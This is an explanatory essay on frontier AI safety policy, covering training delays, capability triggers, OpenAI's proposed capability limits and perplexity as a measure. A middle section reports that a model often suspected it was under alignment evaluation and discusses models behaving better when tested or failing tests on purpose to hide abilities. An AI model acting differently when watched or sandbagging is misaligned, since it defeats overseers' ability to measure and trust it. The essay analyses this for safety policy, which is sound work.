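In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the British government, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing its risks, especially because some risks now appear while a model is still in development. Safeguards that are ready only at release come too late for those risks.

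A developer that is running late can also postpone the danger by slowing down. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A commenter on the post says the company is also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which might shorten the time to build. Anthropic calls six weeks very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Making up the 12 months in the example would take more than eight such delays, so a developer that relied on slowing down alone instead of starting early could lose a lot of ground to competitors.

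Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). This rule doesn't require a forecast, but it only leaves time for checks that take less than two weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to go further and set speed limits that would prevent AI from improving itself without people involved.

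### When nobody acts, or the model recognizes the test

A trigger has no effect unless someone has to respond to it. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners rethink long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. AI has arguably already met their other condition, completing software projects that last several weeks, but the proposal didn't require anyone to act. Many earlier milestones, from passing the bar exam to winning gold medals at mathematics olympiads, also went by without visible change in policy. People tend to get used to a new ability soon after it arrives. A government that wants a trigger to work has to decide in advance who will declare it met and what that person must then do.

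Whoever declares that a capability has arrived will rely on tests, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated in May.

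A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. A model with a reason to seem weaker could likewise fail on purpose when it suspects a test, though better behavior on alignment tests isn't evidence that a model hides its abilities. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that models may recognize tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than it believes.

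If this happens, the trigger comes late and gives less warning. In the 18-month example, a four-month lag between a model's real abilities and its test results would cut the warning from six months to two, so work would have to start 16 months before the trigger instead of 12. Less reliable tests therefore make forecasts more important, but also harder, because forecasters use the same results to estimate how fast AI is improving.

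### Requiring the safeguards first

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter kind of rule. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

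Under this rule, a developer that starts an 18-month safeguard too late has to stop and wait, so poor forecasting loses it time and money instead of exposing everyone else to danger. That is an advantage over a trigger that only starts the work. Anthropic's 2023 policy had the same advantage, but the company replaced it before the rule had forced a long halt. Waiting puts a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals keep going, which is why OpenAI wants the limits to apply to all developers. OpenAI says its own pause in September had "a real competitive cost".

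OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each successive piece of a text that is *N* pieces long, then

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*) ]

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute, and predicting ordinary text doesn't look like a test of anything dangerous, so a model has less reason to fail on purpose. But later training and better tools can make a model much better at hacking, for example, while barely changing its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone could miss the abilities that existing frameworks were written to detect.

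OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and AISI's results suggest this is already getting harder. OpenAI has not said where the limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. Until it does, developers can't work out which safeguards they will need or when to start building them.
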